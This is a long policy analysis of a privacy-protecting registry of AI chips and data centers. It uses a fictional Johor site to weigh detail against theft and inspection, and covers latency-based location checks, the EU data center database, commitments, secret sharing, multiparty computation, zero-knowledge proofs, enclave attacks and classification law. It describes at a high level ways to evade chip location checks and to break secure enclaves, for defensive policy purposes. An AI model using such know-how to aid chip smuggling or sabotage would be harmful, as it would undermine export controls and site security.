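Suppose a fictional company, Kelip Cloud, owns a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to Merbok Labs, a fictional AI developer. Its 24,160 H100s need about 34 megawatts, so the site is small enough to be missing from public maps.

| Field | Full detail | Medium detail | Coarse detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 12 Jalan Kelip, Kulai, Johor | Johor | Malaysia |
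| Owner | Kelip Cloud | Kelip Cloud | Left out |
| End user | Merbok Labs | Merbok Labs | Left out |
| Chips | 24,160 | 16,000 to 32,000 | More than 8,000 |
| Serial numbers | All 24,160 | Left out | Left out |
| Next training run | Starts March 3, 2027 | First half of 2027 | Left out |
| Security measures | Guard rota, alarms, an unmonitored backup link | Passed inspection in October 2026 | Left out |

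From the full record, a thief could learn whose model weights are in the building, when the next run starts and which link is unmonitored, and a saboteur could learn where and when to attack. An inspector on an unannounced visit needs only a list of serial numbers to check whether any chips are missing.

With the medium record, a thief still learns that Merbok Labs rents thousands of chips in Johor, but not how to get at them. A saboteur has to find the building, perhaps by searching satellite images for enough cooling equipment. An inspector can ask Kelip Cloud for the address and count the chips, but the company may already have sold some:

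24,160 − 16,000 = 8,160

Kelip Cloud could sell 8,160 chips, a third of the total, and the site would still be in the same band. At 2023 prices, those chips would be worth between $82 million and $326 million.

An attacker who stole the coarse record would learn only that Malaysia has a site with more than 8,000 chips. But an inspector using the same record would not know whom to visit, and Kelip Cloud could sell two thirds of its chips without making the record wrong. An analyst could still use the record to count large sites in each country.

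An official checking whether each chip is still in Malaysia needs the serial numbers from the full record but only the location from the coarse one, so none of the three columns is ideal for export control.

### Checking the country without the address

A chip can help to show which country it is in without revealing its address. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favors a method that measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

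1. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge.
2. The chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity.
3. The landmark measures the time between the challenge and the answer.

Light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km × milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer from a chip within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away and can't be in China. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make the signal arrive sooner than the cable allows.

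IAPS puts the accuracy of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. GPS can be accurate to about three meters, but equipment costing as little as $200 can fake its signals. IAPS thinks it is probably worth adding a check that a chip is not in a banned country as soon as possible, and that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from China, so a chip's reply would have to reach a landmark there within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

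How much a location check reveals about a chip's position depends on what data the holder keeps. Burga, a supporter quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says the check would reveal "not even where exactly the chip is." But timings from several landmarks might place a chip to within 10 kilometers, and IAPS suggests that regulators could use location checks to find large clusters. A thief with the stored timings could do the same, so the holder should record only the chip's country (e.g. Malaysia) and the date, and delete the rest.

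The technology may be closer to ready than the industry has publicly admitted. Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement the bill's tracking measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the measures "potentially infeasible." Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account.

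Someone could still cheat by extracting a chip's secret key and leaving another machine in Malaysia to answer while the chip works in China. To prevent this, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their hardware instead of by a stored key. Their method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. IAPS also warns about "dark fiber," private cable that avoids the delays of the public internet. If the distance were calculated from ordinary internet speeds, a chip on such a cable would appear closer to the landmark than it is.

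IAPS argues that a central chip registry would make large-scale cheating much harder, so even this low-detail check works best with a list of chips. The check also can't show who is using a chip, so Kelip Cloud's chips would still pass every time if it rented them to a banned Chinese company.

### The European data center database

The European Union has had a database of data centers since September 2024, for energy policy rather than AI. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators must report if a site's computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough for about 360 H100s. The 100,000 chips in the American draft would need 140 megawatts, so the EU threshold is about 280 times lower.

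Operators give a municipality code instead of an address, but they also give the data center's name, owner and operator. Anyone with the database could probably find most of the buildings with a web search. Operators also report how much spare electrical and cooling equipment each site has, which would help a saboteur choose one that a single broken part could shut down.

The reports are at least slow. They are due each May and cover the previous calendar year, so even the newest figures are four and a half months old on arrival, and nothing newer replaces them for another year. If a site grew as fast as the world's record for a single site, it would be about 1.6 times its reported size in the first May and five times by the next:

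2^(4.5/7) ≈ 1.6 and 2^(16.5/7) ≈ 5.1

On the other hand, the regulation sets no date for deleting the reports.

The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU. It gives an average for one type or size of data center only if at least three sites contribute, a rule similar to k-anonymity with *k* = 3. National totals have no such minimum, so if a country had only one reporting site, its total would reveal that site's power. The top size band includes everything above 10 megawatts, so a site with 7,200 H100s falls in the same band as one with a million.

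The EU collects a detailed report from each site but publishes the data only in coarser form. An intruder who broke into the Commission's database could still get every site's report.

The journalists Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, reported that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the confidentiality clause, which the Commission adopted almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told them the clause could violate EU transparency rules, and one said officials should decide case by case what to protect. According to the reporters' sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published site data. Even with the data kept confidential, only 36 percent of eligible sites had reported.

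The newsroom Lighthouse Reports had asked for the data in all 27 member states, as it describes in *Data Centre Silence* (2026). In September it filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. A committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026).

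The Commission plans to publish a little more. It presented a rating scheme on September 21 and expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The labels would grade each site's energy and water efficiency from A to G. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, also lists the site's name, operator, region and size band among the details the labels would show. The draft replaces the municipality code with one for a larger region.

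In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), Lighthouse Reports objects that efficiency ratios hide how much power and water each site uses. Hiding total power use is an advantage for security, because the total would help an adversary estimate the number of chips at a site.

Data centers that support defense and civil protection would be exempt, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). People might then suspect that a well-known site missing from the list is military, much as they might suspect that an official missing from OPM's files is a spy. But as long as most eligible sites don't report, a site's absence is very weak evidence of military use.

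Outsiders have meanwhile compiled a substitute for the data the EU keeps secret. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains*, present estimates from an investigation of about 2,900 active and planned data centers in 32 countries. They and their partners used commercial data, planning documents and satellite images, among other sources. The EU's secrecy still protects the exact figures but does little to hide the sites' locations.

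### What inspectors would lose

The main objection to coarse records is that they can't catch smugglers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. At $40,000 each, that is 25,000 chips. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen have openly sold H100s. An investigator who bought one there could trace it to its first buyer only if someone had recorded the serial number.

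Serial numbers also make inspections much faster. Suppose Kelip Cloud has secretly sold 8,160 chips, and an inspector asks to see ten chips chosen at random from the full list. The chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − (16,000 ÷ 24,160)¹⁰ ≈ 98 percent

If the registry recorded only the size band, the inspector could count every chip in the building and find nothing wrong. Smaller thefts take more work to detect. If 200 chips were missing, the inspector would have to ask to see about 360 chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing.

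Surprise inspections also require inspectors to have the address already, because asking Kelip Cloud where its data center is would warn the company. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because a company could otherwise move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The Chip Security Act's list of possible security measures, however, mentions only "periodic" audits.

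The objection about serial numbers is convincing, but the government does not have to keep the list of them. The manufacturer could give the inspector ten numbers on the morning of the visit, if dealers had told the manufacturer about later sales.

Addresses are harder to do without. Storing them adds little risk for giant sites, which are already on public maps. Smuggled chips are easiest to hide at small sites, but those are also the sites where an adversary would learn the most from a stolen address. An agency that inspects 20 of 500 small sites a year needs only 20 addresses that year, but it has to be able to get any of the 500 without alerting the owner. The local customs office might be able to supply them from its delivery records.

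## Answering questions without exposing the records

An official who consults a registry usually wants one fact, such as whether a company is over a limit or whether a chip is where it should be. Several cryptographic methods can supply that fact while keeping the records unreadable, so a thief who broke into the official's system would find cryptographic fingerprints or fragments of data instead of a list of computing clusters.

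### Fixing a declaration without publishing it

Suppose a regulator wants Kelip Cloud, the fictional owner of the Johor data center, to state today how many chips it has there, but doesn't want to store the number. The company can send a commitment, a short fingerprint of its record. It computes the fingerprint with a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a number, typically 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. At an inspection six months later, the company hands over the record, and the inspector hashes it and compares the result with the stored fingerprint. If the company has changed even one digit, the two won't match.

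Hashing the record alone would not keep it secret, because a chip count is easy to guess. A thief who stole the fingerprint could hash "1 chip," "2 chips" and so on up to 100,000, and a laptop would find the match in less than a second. The company therefore adds a long random number before hashing:

commitment = hash(random number, record)

If the random number has 256 bits, the thief would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values for each possible chip count. The company keeps the number secret until it reveals the number and the record together. If it loses the number, it can no longer prove what it declared.

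A hash tree lets a company with many sites reveal one site's record without revealing the rest. A company with four sites hashes each site's record, using a separate random number for each, then hashes the four results in pairs, and finally hashes the two new results together. The regulator stores only the final hash, called the root.

To open Site 4, the company gives the inspector that site's record and random number, the fingerprint of Site 3, and the joint fingerprint of Sites 1 and 2. The inspector recomputes the root and checks it. The proof grows slowly with the number of sites. For 500 sites it takes nine fingerprints, since 2⁹ = 512. The random numbers also prevent the inspector from testing guesses about Site 3's record against its fingerprint.

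### The nuclear escrow

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a hash tree for nuclear talks with North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wants a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea fears that the list would be used to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. With a hash tree, North Korea's diplomats could bring a single fingerprint that commits them to the whole list without revealing any of it.

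The tree has an entry for every point on a grid laid over the map, about a mile apart:

7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points

North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the entries are empty. These empty entries are useful if the United States suspects an undeclared site. It names the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the entry for that location. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can visit it later in the normal order. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to allow a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden is going on there. The possibility of such a challenge gives a state a reason to declare everything at the outset.

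Each entry also has layers. The outer layer gives the type of site and its status, and it contains a fingerprint of an inner layer. The inner layer lists the number of warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium, and North Korea could reveal it just before an inspection. The inspecting side supplies a random number for each entry, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number.

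Someone still has to choose which entries to open first. Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to prefer to start with known sites, while random selection would give the United States more confidence. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes a way to choose without a treaty partner. A state that had promised to limit its missiles would commit to a declaration of its silos, then have to show satellites that certain silos, selected using a public source of random numbers, were empty.

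A compute registry could use the same method for small sites. Their addresses are valuable to a thief, but inspectors would find it hard to work without them. Each company would commit to a map of its sites, and the regulator would store one root per company. A public draw would then pick the entries to open.

Opening an address still warns the company that inspectors are coming. But inspectors who have already found a building could arrive unannounced and demand the entry for that location. If the entry lists no chips and the inspectors find 3,000, they have caught a false declaration.

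### Splitting a key among several holders

Commitments suit records that can stay with companies. A government that keeps its own encrypted records has to decide who holds the key. It can split the key so that no single office can decrypt the records, using the standard method that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 1,234 and any two of three offices should be able to recover it. The government picks a second number at random, say 166, and draws a straight line:

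f(x) = 1,234 + 166x

BIS receives the point f(1) = 1,400, a court receives f(2) = 1,566 and an auditor receives f(3) = 1,732. Any two points determine the line. If BIS and the auditor cooperate, they find the slope, (1,732 − 1,400) ÷ 2 = 166, and subtract it from BIS's number to get the key, 1,234. BIS can't do this alone, because every possible key lies on some line through its point. Real systems use only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime, since the size of an ordinary number would give BIS a hint.

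To require *k* offices instead of two, the government uses a curve with more terms, where *s* is the key and the other coefficients are random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

If each of the three offices has an independent 5 percent chance of a breach in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent

and the records remain available if one office burns down. If two offices lose their shares, however, nobody can ever open the file.

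There is a weakness at the moment of use. When BIS and the auditor combine their shares, the full key exists on one computer, and an intruder there can copy it. Threshold decryption avoids this. In one common type of encryption, opening a record requires raising a number *c*, which is stored with the record, to the power of the key. BIS and the court can each raise *c* to the power of their own share and send only the result. Because 2 × 1,400 − 1,566 = 1,234,

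(c¹⁴⁰⁰)² ÷ c¹⁵⁶⁶ = c¹²³⁴

The official who combines the results can open this one record but never sees the key or either share. Real systems use numbers so large that working back from the result to the share is impractical. An intruder on the official's computer would get the records opened that day but would need both offices' help to open any others.

The offices have to check each request to open a record. If the court's computer approves every request automatically, a thief with a BIS login can open the whole registry one record at a time.

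### Adding up secret chip counts

Governments can use secure multiparty computation to calculate total national computing capacity without anyone seeing a single company's figure. In this method, several computers work out the result together, but none of them can read the inputs.

Suppose three companies have 40,000, 25,000 and 15,000 chips. Each company splits its count into three numbers that look random but add up to the count, and sends one number to each of three servers run by different organizations.

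| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | True count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 12,000 | 55,000 | −27,000 | 40,000 |
| Company B | −8,000 | 21,000 | 12,000 | 25,000 |
| Company C | 30,000 | −41,000 | 26,000 | 15,000 |
| Sum | 34,000 | 35,000 | 11,000 | 80,000 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to the national total of 80,000. A thief who breaks into Server 1 finds 12,000, −8,000 and 30,000, but learns nothing about any company from them (as before, real systems use remainders to make sure of this). Two servers together can't work out a company's count in this example either, because the third piece could be anything. All three together can, so the organizations that run them must have no reason to collude.

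Adding hidden values is easy, but multiplying, sorting or matching them requires the servers to exchange many messages, which makes larger jobs slow.

### The Estonian tax study

Estonian researchers tried the method on government data in 2015. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) reports that universities suspected computing students were dropping out because companies hired them too early. Testing this required linking tax records to education records, but tax secrecy law was an obstacle.

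The tax board and the education ministry split every value into three pieces before it left their premises. The state information system authority, the finance ministry's computing center and the company Cybernetica each ran one of the servers, which together processed 10,495,760 tax records and 623,361 education records. The analysts, who worked at a separate research center, could send questions and receive summaries but never saw individual records.

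They found that computing students on bachelor's courses worked no more than other students. Only about 20 percent of computing students in the period had graduated.

Preparing the data took 384 hours and 35 minutes of computation, or 16 days. A trial on a larger invented dataset had taken only 60 hours, but its servers were in one laboratory, while those handling the real data had to communicate over the internet. The servers needed about 25 restarts during the study. Each restart could take up to a working day, because three organizations had to coordinate it.

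Mistakes were also slow to correct. One script treated missing income as an unknown value rather than zero, so most students appeared to have no income on record. Correcting this took about six days of computation, and an analyst then lost eight more by accidentally rerunning the old script. Another error, in the codes for whether a student had graduated, went unnoticed for a long time because the resulting graphs looked plausible. The analysts found it too late to rerun everything before the organizations shut down the servers on the agreed date, so they left some graphs out of the final report. Errors are hard to notice when staff can't look at the data, and a regulator looking for odd entries in a chip registry would have the same difficulty.

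Explaining the method to officials and lawyers took several months. The data protection authority eventually decided that the study did not count as processing personal data. The finance ministry's computing center reviewed the source code but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on other researchers' review of it.

The encrypted study kept everyone, and for comparison the researchers ran a parallel study using the alternative, k-anonymity. Requiring groups of at least three in the education data removed between 10 and 30 percent of the students. Applying the same rule to the tax data would have removed 84 to 97 percent.

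The system still had gaps. The servers could see how many groups the data fell into and how large each one was. The education ministry sent the list of students to the tax board in the ordinary way, because hiding that step as well would have taken too much extra work. The system also assumed that each server would follow the procedure, even if its operator tried to look at the data. An operator who deliberately made a server send false results could have spoiled the study.

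Computing a national total from a register of 15 companies takes only addition, which three servers could finish almost at once. Matching millions of serial numbers to sales records would be more like the Estonian job. A two-week wait would be acceptable for an annual report on capacity, but not for a customs officer with a shipment at the dock.

### Matching lists of serial numbers

Suppose investigators have the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips and want to know whether Kelip Cloud has any of them. They don't want to show the company the list, because a dishonest owner would then know which chips to hide. The company doesn't want to hand over its 24,160 serial numbers.

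The two sides can't safely compare hashes of their chips' serial numbers. Serial numbers follow a pattern, so either side could hash likely numbers and check them against the other's list. Adding a random number to each serial number before hashing would prevent this, but the same chip would then have a different hash on each list, and the two sides couldn't find matches.

Private set intersection solves this by having both sides scramble every serial number, each with its own secret. The result is the same whichever side goes first. In a toy example, a public formula turns one serial number into 4, the investigators' secret is 3, and the company's is 5. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

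1. The investigators compute 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and send it to the company.
2. The company computes 18⁵, which leaves 3, and sends that back.
3. The company also scrambles its own serial numbers. If it has the same chip, it computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the investigators.
4. The investigators compute 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3. The two results agree, so the chip is on both lists.

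The investigators learn which of the 1,000 chips on their list the company has admitted to holding, and how many chips the company listed in total. The company learns only that the investigators' list has 1,000 entries. Neither side can undo the other's scrambling when numbers hundreds of digits long replace 23.

A dishonest investigator, or a thief with the investigator's login, could submit every possible serial number and get back the company's entire inventory as "matches". The company should therefore refuse lists above a certain length, or accept only lists that a court has signed. The company can cheat more simply, by leaving the smuggled chips off its own list. If it has already committed to its inventory, it at least can't change that list after learning that investigators are interested.

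### Proving that a total is under a limit

A regulator may need to know only that a company has fewer than 100,000 chips. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company can show this from its cryptographic commitments without revealing the exact count.

One way uses the fact that a negative number can't be a sum of 1s, 2s, 4s, 8s and so on. To keep the numbers small, suppose the limit is 100 and the company has 87 chips. The difference is

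100 − 87 = 13 = 8 + 4 + 1

which in binary is 1101. The company commits to each of the four digits separately, using a kind of commitment that others can add up without opening. It then proves two things: that each hidden digit is a 0 or a 1, and that the digits add up to 100 minus the number of chips it has committed to. If it really had 105 chips, the difference would be −5 and no set of digits would work.

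To prove that a hidden digit is 0 or 1, the company answers random challenges that a liar could pass only by luck. If a liar has a 50% chance of passing each challenge, the chance of passing all 128 is 2⁻¹²⁸. The regulator learns only that the company is under the limit.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) takes this much further, with a design that would suit a registry of individual chips well. Each warhead has a "passport," a chain of entries that record its location, its status and what its owner has done to it. Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for repair, its owner sends the other country a commitment to the new entry, along with a proof that the change obeys the treaty. The treaty might, for example, set a minimum time for rail journeys or allow dismantling only at approved sites. The other country can't tell which warhead has changed or even how many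 there are. At agreed intervals, it may pick a few entries and ask to see particular fields.

The rules for chips might allow transfers only between approved countries and ban the sale of any chip already marked as destroyed. Officials checking the proofs would not learn who had bought which chips.

Perry's prototype needs about 37 minutes of computing for each entry, but the other side can check a proof in under 25 milliseconds, and the proof is only 384 bytes long. At that speed, a million chip sales a year would require

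1,000,000 × 37 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 70 computers

running day and night. That is affordable for an industry that sells chips at tens of thousands of dollars each. Much of the time goes on hash functions that American and Russian officials would accept. A newer one designed for such proofs takes about 4,000 steps where the standard American function takes 826,000. The prototype also combines an American and a Russian hash function, so that each country has to trust only its own. A joint registry between the United States and China would probably need something similar.

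Opening part of an entry can reveal more than its owner intended. If one field shows that a warhead was under repair, the other country knows the warhead did not move at that step, and so also learns its location in the previous entry. Partly opened entries about a chip would reveal its history in the same way.

### Secure enclaves and encrypted search

The methods so far answer questions planned in advance. An official may also want to search a registry freely, for example to list every site rented by Merbok Labs, the fictional tenant in Johor. A cloud company that stores the registry encrypted and never has the key can't run that search.

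A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and hides it from everything else on the machine, including the cloud company's own software. The enclave first sends the official's computer an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The official's computer checks the attestation, then sends the key and the question. The enclave decrypts the records, searches them and returns the answer. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that this arrangement separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data.

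In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine can defeat this protection. The *TEE.fail* attack (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it secondhand, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. It defeated the enclaves of Intel and AMD, and through them those of Nvidia's AI chips. Two other 2025 attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek.

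The attackers could also forge attestations, which is worse for a registry than losing one machine's data. An official's computer could find the signature valid and send the key to a machine with no protection.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect whoever runs the server to guard it. Intel has indicated that it can't fix its current processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic and proposes proving where the machine is instead. An organization would sign a certificate for each processor in its guarded buildings, and users would check it along with the attestation, which takes about five milliseconds. This would stop an outsider from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a government data center, but it would not help against the organization's own staff.

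Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

An enclave in a government's own guarded room is still worth having because it adds a barrier against remote hackers, who caused most of the known breaches. Using an enclave does much less to justify storing the registry with a company the government doesn't trust.

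Searchable encryption doesn't need special hardware. The official's computer replaces each searchable word with a fingerprint that can be produced only with a secret key. To search for "Merbok Labs," the computer sends the matching fingerprint, and the server returns the encrypted rows that contain it. The server never receives the name or the unencrypted contents of the rows.

An intruder watching the server can still see which rows a search returns, how many there are and how often the same search recurs. If a search always returns seven rows, and only one developer is publicly known to rent seven sites, the intruder can guess the developer's name. Timing also reveals information. If officials look up one row five times in a week after ignoring it for a year, an accomplice who knows that the row belongs to a smuggler could warn the smuggler that an inspection is likely. The registry's holder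 can hide some of this with decoy searches and extra rows, but those make every search slower.

### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Several recent studies apply these methods to agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes that companies declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. A government would then check that the declarations are true and complete. Declarations of use would contain model weights and training code, so companies would submit them only through enclaves or through small clusters that both sides have secured. Such a cluster would take in a lot of data but output very little, perhaps just "pass" or "fail."

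The paper considers lists of who owns which cluster less sensitive. It concedes that an enemy could use such a list to choose targets, but points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. By that reasoning, a list of large sites may not need elaborate cryptography, and a spy would gain little from locations already on public maps. The argument is less reassuring for small sites and for states that never agreed to exchange information.

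*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers three goals: finding AI chips, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that safety test results are genuine. A registry helps mostly with finding chips. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a developer could cryptographically commit to its training data without revealing it, so that an inspector could later check whether the developer had substituted other data.

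The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of this in a small pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using existing enclave technology to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of the technology.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the most systematic assessment of readiness, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, are at the deployable end. Proof that a developer trained a model as it claims, and meters inside chips that count their operations, are among the least mature, although a treaty would need them most. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate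 that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough, so they might not be ready for a treaty signed today until 2032 or later.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, favors chips that could report how much computing a developer used without exposing its code. But it says that commercial designs would first need much stronger protection against well-funded attackers with physical access to the chip.

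The methods a registry needs are more mature than those for checking a training run. Cryptographic commitments and methods for adding up hidden figures use decades-old mathematics, and Estonia has run computations on millions of real records without revealing them. The difficult part is connecting the registry's numbers to actual chips.

### What cryptography can't fix

None of these methods shows whether a declaration was true in the first place. If Kelip Cloud has secretly sold 8,160 of its chips, it can still commit to 24,160, open the entry on request and prove that its total is under the limit. Every check will succeed until someone counts the chips. Perry's design relies on national warhead databases, which each country keeps accurate because losing track of a warhead is dangerous. A smuggler has no such reason to be honest, so the regulator still needs inspections.

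Cryptography also cannot protect an answer once an official has it. As at OPM, an intruder who controls the official's account can read whatever appears on the official's screen. Threshold decryption and private matching reduce the exposure by limiting how many records appear there, but they do not protect the records that do.

A series of answers can also reveal an exact figure, even if each proof leaks nothing beyond its own answer. Suppose an official may ask whether Kelip Cloud has fewer chips than any number the official chooses, and the company proves each answer in zero knowledge. If the answers show that it has fewer than 50,000 chips, then fewer than 25,000, but not fewer than 12,500, the official knows the count is between 12,500 and 24,999. Each question halves the remaining range, so seventeen are enough to find any count up to 100,000, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072.

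One remedy is to add a little random error to each total. The Estonian system could do this, but the researchers left the feature off because they wanted accurate results. If each answer has a fresh error, a user can ask the same question repeatedly and average the errors out. The average of 100 answers would be about ten times as precise as a single answer. The holder therefore has to limit the number of questions and count them across all users, since a thief with several stolen logins could divide the questions among them. A customs officer checking a suspicious shipment might then find that colleagues had already used up the month's questions about the company.

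## Classifying the registry and what secrecy costs

Once an official has read an answer from the registry, only rules and the threat of punishment control what happens to it. American law protects such records in four ways, and one registry could use several at once.

| Protection | Who may read the record | Storage | Penalty for disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act | Not specified | Not specified | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison, if willful |
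| Freedom of information exemption | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Controlled unclassified information | Anyone with a lawful government purpose | Behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked door | Usually discipline at work, sometimes prison |
| Secret | Cleared people who need it for their work | Approved safes or separate networks | Up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act |

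### From business confidentiality to Secret

Section 705(d) would have covered companies' answers under the 2024 BIS draft. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* bars officials from disclosing information that a company asked them to keep confidential, unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defense. The penalty applies only to willful violations, so an official who emailed the wrong spreadsheet by mistake, as the British defense official did, would not have committed this crime. A company that willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalty as an official who willfully leaks the answer.

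The section doesn't specify which government staff may read the records. Until 1992, it had a stricter paragraph that let a price control office share data it had collected in the early 1950s only with Congress and the Justice Department, but the section has no such limit for companies' filings today.

A little-noticed provision could help a registry by letting a company leave its original documents where they are if it supplies a certified copy or agrees with the government on what they contain. BIS could in principle read a developer's security plan at the developer's office and take away only an agreed sentence about its contents.

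Most of the Defense Production Act is also due to expire on September 30, 2026, a date Congress extended from January 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill described in the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years. A registry meant to last for decades would need a confidentiality rule that Congress doesn't have to keep renewing.

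The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information would probably cover companies' filings. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, that exemption has covered commercial records that a company customarily keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep them private too. It would not cover an investigator's own finding that a Malaysian cloud provider is a front, but the exemption for law enforcement records might.

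Controlled unclassified information is sensitive information that the government does not classify but that a law or policy requires it to protect. People don't need a security clearance to read it. The records in CSAT, the chemical plant database, were in one such category, called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Readers had to take training and show that they needed the information, and courts in enforcement cases had to treat it as if it were classified. Despite these rules, an intruder got into CSAT's Ivanti device in 2024.

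Another label, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, exempts records from federal and state disclosure laws. A federal employee who knowingly discloses them can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. Regulators can't use the information to enforce rules against the companies that provided it. But the label covers only information that companies provide voluntarily, so a mandatory registry would not qualify.

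Officials may classify information as Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security. Readers then need a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a reason to see it. Classification would protect the government's copy of a company's chip count, but the company could still tell anyone the number.

### What classification would add

The main benefit of classifying the registry is that it would be kept on a separate network. A government could also keep an unclassified registry on an isolated computer, but officials could abandon that precaution more easily. OPM, for example, went years without enforcing the two-factor login that federal rules required, whereas an official who moves Secret files to an ordinary laptop risks prison.

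Classified systems also leak. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with a clearance and a valid login, copied about 250,000 State Department cables from the military's Secret network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The government had given many more people access to such files after the September 11 attacks, because agencies had failed to share what they knew about the attackers. As a result, an analyst in Iraq could read embassy reports from around the world.

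A clearance presumably makes each reader less likely to leak, but the number of readers matters too. Suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the file in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

- 1 − 0.999⁶ ≈ 0.6 percent with six readers
- 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent with 500 readers

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but six uncleared readers would create as much risk as 500 cleared ones only if each were about 80 times as likely to leak. Limiting access to a few people may therefore protect the registry more than classifying it Secret.

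### What companies, allies and the public lose

A company can't correct an entry it isn't allowed to see. According to the Federal Register, the 2024 draft gave companies 14 days to resubmit a filing that BIS found incomplete, but BIS can make mistakes too. Suppose an analyst confuses Kelip Cloud, the fictional data center owner in Johor, with a banned Chinese company that has a similar name. If the entry is Secret, Kelip Cloud may notice only that its suppliers keep failing to get export licenses.

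Something similar happened to Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form incorrectly, which put her on the no-fly list. She sued, and the agent's error came out only as the case went to trial in 2013. A registry could reduce this problem by letting companies see everything they submitted and classifying only what the government added. But those additions are also the entries most likely to make a company lose its license.

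Cleared staff are hard to find quickly. The backlog of federal background investigations peaked at about 725,000 in 2018. It had grown partly because OPM dropped USIS, its largest investigation contractor, after hackers broke into the company. The shortage would hardly affect a register of a few dozen companies, which needs only a handful of cleared officials. A chip registry would have to clear hundreds of export officers and inspectors, and it could not give a newly hired database engineer an account until the clearance came through.

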